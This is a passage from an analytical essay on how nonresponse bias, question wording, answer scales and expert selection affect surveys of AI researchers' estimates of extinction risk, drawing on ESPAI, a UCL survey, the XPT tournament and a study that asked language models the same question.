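The median falls below 5% once *r*, the response rate of people above that line divided by the rate of those below it, passes about 1.4, because fewer than half the field would then give 5% or more. Response rates of 17.4% above the line and 12.7% below it would be enough, a difference no organiser would notice. The claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% is therefore fragile. It is much harder to attribute the worried minority to response bias, since even at a ratio of 3 about one researcher in six would give extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more.

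A higher response rate does not necessarily reduce bias. If *r* is the same in two surveys, the bias is the same, whether 4% or 15% of people reply. If instead ρ is the same, UCL's 4% would produce about twice the error of ESPAI's 15%, because √(0.96/0.04) is 4.9 and √(0.85/0.15) is 2.4. Nobody knows which stays constant from one survey to another. A high response rate does limit how large *r* can be. If 80% of the invited authors had replied and 38% of them were worried, *r* could be at most 1.4, because the worried group's response rate cannot exceed 100%. With a 15% response rate, *r* could be as high as 10.

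Self-selection can most easily reverse a survey's result when the result is close. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Neither the headline nor the summary gives the response rate or explains how the organisers found the researchers. A 55% majority of respondents, for example, would correspond to a minority of the field if supporters were more than 1.22 times as likely to reply as other researchers.

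### What the checks reveal about the ratio

Nobody can observe *r* directly, because the nonrespondents' opinions are unknown. The debate over ESPAI is largely about how far from 1 *r* could plausibly be.

The best evidence that worried researchers were about as likely to respond as others comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. Among those who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. As AI Impacts argues, someone who barely remembers thinking about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it.

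This check rules out the simplest worry, that committed safety advocates produced the 5%. But it is less sensitive than it seems, because so many people give the same round answers. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. A group's median falls in the middle band whenever fewer than half its members answer below that band and fewer than half answer above it, so two groups can share a median of about 5% even if 30% of one and 49% of the other give 10% or more. The check also covers only people who replied. A researcher who has thought little about the subject because it seems silly may ignore the email, and the answers of inattentive researchers who did reply would not reveal this.

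A similar calculation puts an upper limit on how much AI safety researchers, who probably do reply more often, could have skewed the results. A handful of them wrote to the organisers to make sure that colleagues had received invitations. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and most safety researchers would presumably choose that answer. If all of these people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and none of them should have been in the sample, removing them would cut the share giving 10% or more from 38% to 31%. The share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change.

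Sceptics who refuse to take part could have an effect of similar size. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts estimates that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions, and considers even that figure unlikely. Suppose it is right, and that all of these people would have answered below 5% while the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents. Then 53% of the field would answer 5% or more. The median would fall below 5% if the refusers made up 16% of nonrespondents. Combining the 10% figure with the removal of every respondent who has a particular interest lowers the share answering 5% or more to about 48%, so the median stays at 5% or more under either pessimistic assumption alone but not under both.

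Roughly 490 people, about 15% of those who looked at the questions, left the survey without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts concludes that the possible bias is small, which is likely, since many must have left for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. But in the worst case, in which all 490 would have answered below 5%, the share at 5% or more among people who opened the survey would drop to 49%.

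People may also be more or less likely to reply if they recognise the organisers, because AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community. The organisers found that changing the logos and affiliations on the invitation made little difference to response rates. They also reasoned that people who took their first degree in the United States and people who work in industry were more likely to know the group, but academics and people who took their first degree in Europe or Asia also had medians of at least 5%. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who published at the four venues new to the 2023 round, who could not have received earlier invitations through those venues, held similar opinions to those who published at the original two.

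In the discussion of the 2022 round under *2022 ai expert survey results*, one participant could not think of a good way to measure selection bias. Another suggested collecting personal details about nonrespondents, finding out which groups reply less, and testing whether those groups answer differently. The organisers did this in 2023. Grace and colleagues summarise the result as most groups responding at similar rates, but some of the exceptions are large:

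- **Gender.** Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average invited author, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.
- **Region.** People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.
- **Seniority.** Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part.

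The first of these gaps probably raises the published probabilities of catastrophe a little, and the second lowers them. The AI Impacts figures clearly support the finding that seniority had little effect on opinion if we measure seniority by citations, but less clearly if we measure it by time in the field.

| Respondents | Share giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
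| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |

More than half of the researchers with 20 or more years in their field gave less than 5%, so the median for that group is below the headline figure. The group may be small, in which case chance could explain part of the difference. If its members also reply less often, as highly cited authors do, the published share is slightly too high. But if they made up a tenth of the field and differed from other researchers by ten points, correcting for their lower response rate would shift the share by only a fraction of a point.

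### The case against the survey

In January 2024, readers of a forum post called *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued about the survey's 15% response rate. One critic worried that nonresponse bias could be large. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how large, and offered an example in which researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer as others. If that were true of the roughly 40% of respondents who gave extinction or a similar outcome a 10% chance, people with that view would make up 18% of the field.

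The 18% is less than half the published share, and the median researcher's estimate would be well below 5%. But nearly a fifth of the people who publish at the leading AI venues would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A ratio of 3 is hard to reconcile with the vague invitation and with responses from people who had given the subject little thought. Ratios between 1 and 1.5 are much more plausible, though the median falls below 5% within that range.

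Other critics object to what the survey asks. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich notes that some questions assume that machines able to do every possible task will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks the survey focuses on how much people should worry, and that a careful analysis of risks would be more useful. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

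Van Erven's objection also matters for sampling. He counts as a respondent in 2023, but a researcher who regrets taking part is less likely to do it again. If people who find the questions speculative drop out after one round while those who find them important return, average concern in the sample could rise with each round even if nobody's opinion changed. The 2023 expansion from two venues to six would have hidden such a trend in that round, since most of the invited authors were new. Comparing the 2023 answers of people who replied to the 2024 invitation with those of people who ignored it would reveal the trend.

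The critics also disagree on the direction of the bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and an invitation about "the future of AI progress" may well appeal to them. Such optimism could raise or lower their estimates of catastrophe, as it could for the people AI companies attract. *r* could therefore be below 1, in which case the true share giving 10% or more would be above 38%.

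### Correcting for the people who did not reply

Statisticians have several ways to adjust for nonresponse, all of which try to estimate the result the organisers would have got if every invited author had replied. That result would still measure the field's opinion rather than the risk itself. These methods also cannot correct for career self-selection, because people who never joined the field were never invited.

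Survey organisers can weight answers by traits they know even for nonrespondents, such as gender and number of citations. They divide the invited authors into groups by these traits, average the respondents' answers in each group, and combine the averages in proportion to each group's share of the invited authors.

Women make up about 10% of the authors. If they reply at 66% of the average rate, they will be 6.6% of the respondents. To correct for this, the organisers would count each woman's answer about 1.5 times and each man's 0.96 times. The effect is small. Even if the share of women who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were 20 points lower than the share of men, weighting would lower the overall share only from 57.8% to 57.1%.

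Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who reply hold the same views on average as the people who don't, so that, for example, women who answered can represent women who did not. If the worried members of every group are more likely to reply, every group's average is biased in the same direction, and weighting doesn't remove that bias. Small differences between weighted and unweighted results are therefore weak evidence that a survey is unbiased.

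It would be better to weight by a trait closely tied to opinion about AI risk. Two widely signed open letters on AI safety appeared in 2023, before ESPAI went out, and their signatories are public. The organisers could check whether invited authors who signed replied to the survey more often than those who did not. A large difference would be the most direct evidence yet that *r* is above 1. This comparison would not be conclusive, because most researchers sign nothing, including many who are worried about AI risk. But unlike a survey question, the letters provide information about people who never opened the survey.

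Selection models use the way answers change as more people reply to predict what everyone would say. The economist James Heckman developed them in the 1970s to estimate what wages people outside the workforce would earn.

In the model, each person has a hidden willingness to reply, which follows a bell curve across the population. People reply if their willingness is above some threshold. When 15% reply, the respondents' average willingness is 1.55 standard deviations above the population's. When 40% reply, it is only 0.97 standard deviations above, because less eager people have joined. This gap, called the inverse Mills ratio, is zero when everybody replies. If opinion is correlated with willingness, the respondents' average answer will differ from the population's in proportion to the ratio.

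Suppose organisers offer one random group $50 and get a 15% response rate and a mean estimate of 9%. They offer another random group much more and get a 40% response rate and a mean of 7.8%. The second group's mean is 1.2 points lower and its inverse Mills ratio is 0.59 lower, a slope of about 2 points per unit. Extending this line to a ratio of zero gives a mean of 5.8% for the whole field.

This calculation assumes that something changes people's willingness to reply without changing their opinion. A randomly assigned payment is a good candidate. ESPAI's pilot had this design, with 1,003 people in each group, but at the survey's overall response rate each group would have produced only about 150 replies. The calculation also assumes that willingness and opinion together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Opinions about catastrophe aren't bell-shaped, since many people choose 5%, few give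 very high answers, and the mean is nearly twice the median.

The results are also imprecise. Suppose the answers in the example had a standard deviation of 15 points and each group contained 600 respondents. Chance would typically shift the difference between the two means by about 0.9 points, nearly as much as the 1.2-point difference the model uses. If the true difference were 0.6, the estimate for the whole field would be 7.4%, not 5.8%. Without a random payment or something similar, the estimate for nonrespondents would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

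The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with no assumptions about nonrespondents and calculating the range of answers that are still possible. About 15% of the invited authors replied, and 38% of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which is 5.7% of all invited authors. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondent agrees with them, to about 91%, if all of the missing 85% do.

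By the same reasoning, the field's mean probability of extremely bad outcomes, which was 9% among respondents, could be anywhere from 1% to 86%. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half the field did not answer.

The range from 6% to 91% is a starting point for seeing how each assumption changes the estimate. It is too wide to be a realistic measure of the uncertainty, because its endpoints would be correct only if all 15,681 nonrespondents thought alike, which is implausible.

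| Assumption | Possible share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 91% |
| Worried people are at least as likely to reply as others | 6% to 38% |
| Neither group is more than twice as likely to reply as the other | 23% to 55% |
| Worried people are between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to reply | 29% to 38% |

A reader who accepts the arguments based on the vague invitation and on the people who had thought little about AI might choose the last row. A reader who doubts them can choose another row and see how the bounds change. The bounds can't show which assumption is right, but two people who disagree about the survey can use them to identify which assumptions they disagree about.

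The critic in the forum exchange proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead of all of them and offering each a much higher fee, such as $100, to get a higher response rate for less money. ESPAI's $50 payments came to about $139,000 if every respondent claimed one. At $100 each, the smaller survey would cost less only if fewer than 1,389 people replied, or 35% of those invited. If 35% replied, and 38% of them were again worried, the possible share of worried researchers among everyone invited would narrow from 6–91% to 13–78%, with no assumptions about those who didn't reply. The sample would be half the size, but random error is already small enough that bias matters far more.

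Organisers could get more for their money by following up with people who ignored the first invitation. Suppose they picked 500 of the 15,681 nonrespondents at random and offered them $300 each, with personal emails and phone calls. If 300 replied and 25% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more, the best estimate for the whole field would be 27%. This weights the 25% by the nonrespondents' share of the total (85%) and the original respondents' figure of 38% by theirs (15%). The follow-up would cost $90,000. The random error on the 25% would be about 2.5 points, which is acceptable for judging whether the true figure is nearer 38% or 23%.

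This design surveys a random sample of the 15,681 people instead of relying on an assumption about all of them. The 200 who still refused would represent about a third of the field, and the estimate of 27% assumes they resemble the 300 who accepted. With no assumption about them, the possible range is 18% to 52%, which is much narrower than before but still wide.

Paying people to respond has limits. Some who answer only for $300 may click through without much thought, so organisers would need to check the quality of their answers, for instance by comparing how long they took. Researchers who object to the questions, as van Erven came to, may refuse at any price, and their absence is the most likely to bias the result. Organisers could ask the remaining refusers one short question, such as whether they think the risk of extinction from AI is above or below 5%. Many people who won't complete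 a survey would answer that in a one-line email.

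## How wording and answer scales move the numbers

A one-line email asking whether the risk of extinction from AI is above or below 5% would reach some people who ignored the survey, but it would also suggest that 5% is a sensible figure. Such a framing effect would distort a survey even if every researcher replied truthfully.

ESPAI's organisers tested for framing effects by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, so any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

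### Three versions of the extinction question

The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another version specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording. Everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

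| What the 2023 question asked about | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by loss of control over AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five categories | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

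In one place, Grace and colleagues describe the shares for the three extinction questions as people who gave more than 10%, and in another as people who gave at least 10%. Only "at least" fits the data, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

The answers to the loss-of-control question are inconsistent with the answers to the general one. Every future in which people lose control of AI and die out is also one in which AI causes extinction, and the general question covers other futures as well, such as one in which terrorists use AI to design a pathogen. The loss-of-control question should therefore get the lower answer, but its median was twice as high.

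The doubling exaggerates the difference. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so the median moved from one to the other when the share giving 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, passing half. That 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.4 points, so chance alone could produce it. Even equal answers would be incoherent, though, because the estimate for loss of control should be lower by the probability people give to the other causes. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two questions, but with only about 150 people in each group.

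In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario required an extra event. A named cause makes a scenario easier to picture, and people tend to judge scenarios they can easily picture as more probable. Naming "human inability to control" AI as a cause may have the same effect on researchers.

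As expected, fewer people gave 10% or more in the version with the 100-year limit than in the general version, but the difference is small. Either most respondents think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

### Round numbers, fifty-fifty and ready-made categories

The mean was 9% for the question with five outcomes and 16.2% for the general extinction question. The five-outcome question should have had the higher mean, because it told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the risk, and because its "extremely bad" category can include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment.

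People who have no idea about a probability often answer 50%, meaning "it could go either way". These answers barely move a median of 5%, but if one respondent in ten gives them, they contribute 5 points to the mean. When a question has five boxes to fill, the equivalent answer is 20% in each. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split across the categories offered, so dividing one category into two tends to increase its total probability.

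A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of the person's real belief and the equal split. Call the weight on the equal split *w* and the average real belief *b*. The two ESPAI means then give two equations:

16.2 = 50*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*

9 = 20*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 7.2 = 30*w*, so *w* is 0.24 and *b* is about 5.5%. Under this model, both means overstate what respondents believe, and the mean from the stand-alone question overstates it more. Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the fit is not evidence for the model. The questions also didn't ask about exactly the same outcome. Organisers could test the model by offering ten outcomes instead of five, which should lower the mean for "extremely bad" to about 6.6% if the model is right.

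### The date depends on which blank people fill in

ESPAI's questions about when AI will reach a milestone came in two formats. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each one. Both formats collect the same information, and each respondent had the same format throughout.

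People who filled in years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, around 2040, while people who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that a list ending at 50 years makes half a century seem a normal time to consider, so people spread their probability across the list.

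The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That move is still evidence of a change in opinion, because both surveys mixed the two formats and the framing effect largely cancels when we compare the years. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A survey that keeps its wording the same can measure a trend well even when the level is in doubt.

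The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is still larger. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, by 2047, and of "full automation of labor", which covers all occupations, by 2116, about 70 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three published surveys.

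Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general.

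These dates affect estimates of the chance of catastrophe by a given year. Suppose a researcher thinks catastrophe can come only after full automation, and that its chance is 10% once full automation arrives. Their estimate for the century is 7.5% if the word "tasks" leads them to put a 75% chance on full automation by 2100, and 4% if the word "occupations" leads them to put it at 40%.

### One in 15 million

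The largest framing effect on record in this field comes from the organisers of the XPT, a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presented the tournament's results in 2023, and the full report included a survey of 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

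In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for all causes, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

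If researchers reacted to the format in the same way, ESPAI's 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, for several reasons:

- A person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would arrive at 5.
- If 5% really meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would also need some hidden meaning.
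- Only one study has found the effect, in a group with no special knowledge of AI, and nobody has shown that the smaller answers are the more reliable ones.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures, though they have had more time to come across examples of rare events.

The points about whole numbers and hidden meanings are correct, but they apply equally to the college graduates. Their median was also 5% in percentages, and it fell to 1 in 15 million when the format changed, a drop too large for rounding to explain. Many people probably have no figure in mind until they see the scale, and then choose one that looks reasonable on it. On a percentage scale 5% looks small, but on a list that includes the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president, a small chance has to be one in millions.

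The point about researchers who have thought more about the risk is weak because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it. The same problem complicates all comparisons between specialists and others.

AI Impacts is right to question the reliability of the lower answers, and a rough calculation supports its doubts. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 77 years, humanity would last over a billion years on average, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Even someone who dismisses AI and nuclear war has little reason to give an estimate that low, so the examples probably pulled the graduates' answers too low. The percentage scale may still have pulled answers too high.

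The remaining difference is in the population. In a comment under the announcement, an institute employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect in XPT itself, because most of its experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If the effect on AI researchers, measured in powers of ten, were a third as large as on the graduates, their median would fall by a factor of about 90, from 5% to 0.06%. At a tenth of the size, it would fall to 1.3%.

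The experiment also changed two things at once, the answer scale and the list of examples. To separate their effects, organisers could randomly assign researchers to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples, and "1 in X" with examples. A reader suggested also testing a list of mostly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100). If answers rise with that list, the examples account for much of the effect. The institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for further research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

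### Asking researchers what worries them

Asking about extinction makes respondents think about it. In Scientific American's report on the 2023 survey, Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part after reading the questions, argued that almost any result could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a serious possibility. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' later answers would show whether topic order matters.

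The UCL survey *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by not mentioning any risk in its main question, which was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 usable responses, 3,718 included a written answer to this question. Researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

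The team uses this result to argue that the debate about extinction misrepresents AI researchers. But the 3.4% depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these brings the total to at most 8.4%, and including "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) brings it to at most 12%. These are upper limits because one answer could belong to several categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete and that a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

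Even 3.4% is compatible with ESPAI's result that 58% of researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. If all 3,718 people thought this way, none of them would name extinction in the open question. ESPAI's own respondents had similar priorities when they rated eleven scenarios for the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

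An open question shows what comes to mind first, without the wording suggesting an answer. It is a better guide than a direct question to what researchers want policymakers to deal with today, but it reveals almost nothing about the probability they give to an outcome they did not mention. A direct question gets an estimate from everyone, including people who had none until asked, and it cannot show how much the subject matters to them. Organisers who want both kinds of information could ask the same people the open question first and the probability question later.

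### What panellists will say in 2030

People who report a survey sometimes misread their own question. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first results from its standing panel of AI experts, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

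The institute had instead asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a forecast of how the panel would vote. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

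A panellist's forecast of the vote can be far from her own probability of rapid progress. She might see a 20% chance of rapid progress and expect 85% of her colleagues to recognise it if it happens. If it doesn't, she might expect 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, because people interpret the descriptions differently. Her forecast of the vote should then be 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%. A colleague who sees a 29% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer, so readers can't infer either person's beliefs from the 29%. At least one participant also admitted to answering with a plain probability of rapid progress, so the published average mixes answers to different questions.

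The institute asked for a forecast of the panel's view because experts may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That would make a direct forecast of progress impossible to score, but the panel's votes can be counted. A forecast of the panel's view may also be less affected by one person's stubbornness. One of the people who worked on the report made the fair point that this was one question out of 18 and that the main findings rested on others.

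Readers also criticised the scenarios because even the slow one had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and the question offered no option for less progress. The institute had asked for the best match among the three, so a panellist who expected AI to stall would have had to choose "slow". The team agreed to state this condition when reporting the results.

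The same temptation exists with AI catastrophe. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so organisers may ask experts to predict what other experts will say, which can be scored. They should label the results as predictions of other experts' answers and also ask directly about the risk.

### The answer of 241 language models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question in November 2026. He ran each model five times at every reasoning level it offers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

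This is probably weaker evidence for a figure of about 10% than 241 separate opinions would be, because the models learned from much of the same text, including news stories about surveys and the estimates of famous researchers. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train their models.

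Shared sources reduce the value of a large group because they make its members' errors correlated. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two members have a correlation of *c*, then *n* members are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. The 241 models are therefore worth about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1.

The formula also applies to people. A researcher who has never worked through the question but has read that experts put the risk at 5% may well answer 5%. ESPAI's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Only respondents after 2016 could have copied it from ESPAI. Human answers vary about five times as much as the models' answers (a standard deviation of 23 points against 4.6), so copying cannot explain most of them, but it could explain some of the answers at 5%.

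Some of Kauk's results might suggest that the models did more than repeat figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because capable models assess their own abilities more accurately, or because they have absorbed more writing about AI risk. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, which is what we would expect if the models were recalling a figure, but also if they had reached a sound estimate without it.

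The models' prompt also differed slightly from the researchers' question. Kauk copied ESPAI's sentence word for word, but then, in the same message, described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe and asked which was most likely. People tend to give higher probabilities after reading a list of possible causes, and models trained on human writing may do the same. The difference between the models' 10% and the researchers' 5% could partly come from that list.

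Kauk used a single English prompt and recommends varying it, and the experiments in this section would make good tests. If a model's answers reflect a judgment about the risk, it should give loss of control a probability no higher than that of AI catastrophe in general, and its estimate should stay about the same when the scale changes from percentages to "1 in X". His study took 3,330 queries, so researchers could try dozens of wordings on models before paying people to answer any of them.

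### Questions that do less damage

Collecting more replies does not reduce wording error, but assigning several wordings at random does. If reasonable wordings differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, then using *k* wordings across *n* people gives the overall average a typical error of about √(τ²/*k* + σ²/*n*). With τ at 5 points, wording contributes an error of 5 points if organisers use one wording and 2.5 if they use four, however many people reply. The formula assumes that the wordings err in different directions. If they all use a percentage scale that inflates every answer, averaging them does not remove the inflation. Organisers should therefore vary the scale as well, and publish the result for each version next to the average.

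Odds scales such as "1 in X" let people express probabilities too small for whole percentages. These scales need neutral examples, spread evenly from common events to very rare ones. Alternatively, respondents can first pick an order of magnitude from a list of ranges, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then choose a figure within it. The list itself can influence answers, so half the respondents should see it start at the rare end.

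Consistency checks look for contradictions within one person's answers. ESPAI gave each respondent only one version of the extinction question, so it can show that two groups disagree but not how many individuals contradict themselves. Organisers could ask some respondents about loss of control and then about all causes, point out any contradiction, and let them revise. Coherence is only a minimum standard, because people who notice the connection may adjust one answer to fit the other without thinking harder about either. Someone who answers 40% for loss of control and 50% for all causes is coherent but could be badly wrong.

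Clear definitions would remove another source of confusion. AI Impacts acknowledges that ESPAI cannot show how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, and that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. Asking about each separately would settle this, but Fox and Clemen's work implies that splitting the outcome may also raise the total. Definitions can also become too long. The institute's question about AI progress ran to more than three pages, nearly all of them scenario descriptions, with no reminder of the question at the end.

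Every improvement in wording makes new answers harder to compare with old ones, so ESPAI has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016. Organisers can change the wording and still keep results comparable over time by giving a random half of respondents the old wording and the rest the new wording for one round. The gap between the two halves' answers measures the effect of the change.

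## Which experts to count and how to combine them

Even when questions are carefully worded, experts give many different answers, so anyone who wants a single figure has to decide whose answers to count and how to average them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), these two decisions alone can change the estimated probability of extinction by AI from 0.38% to almost 4%.

### Four months of paid argument

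The Forecasting Research Institute ran XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Everyone estimated the probability that AI, nuclear war and other causes would bring about human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events. The work had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
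3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

At every stage participants also wrote down their reasons, more than five million words in all.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the design. Paying for accuracy on long-range questions was difficult because a bonus due in 2100 would motivate nobody. For the nearer questions, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. For the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates with no reward for accuracy, then earned money for predicting what superforecasters and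 experts would say.

Karger described an experiment that supports paying for such predictions. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups to forecast short-run events. One group was unpaid, one was paid for being right, and one was paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. However, the XPT medians that people quote are the unpaid answers.

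Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because more than half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low figures. Anyone who shared their view could predict the majority by assuming that others thought the same way.

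### Who took part

The organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks to find experts, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers accepted more experts on AI than on climate change because they had more questions about AI.

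Karger calls the result "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasting, and says some of the experts were younger than people usually expect. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. The 42% covers experts on all subjects, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower. ESPAI's organisers could compare respondents with a list of everyone they invited, but XPT had no such list, so nobody can calculate how far its experts differ from the rest of their fields.

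Experts also dropped out more often, with about 51% leaving before the end compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Hadshar's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the two counts must be swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction by AI.

| Group | People who answered | Median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
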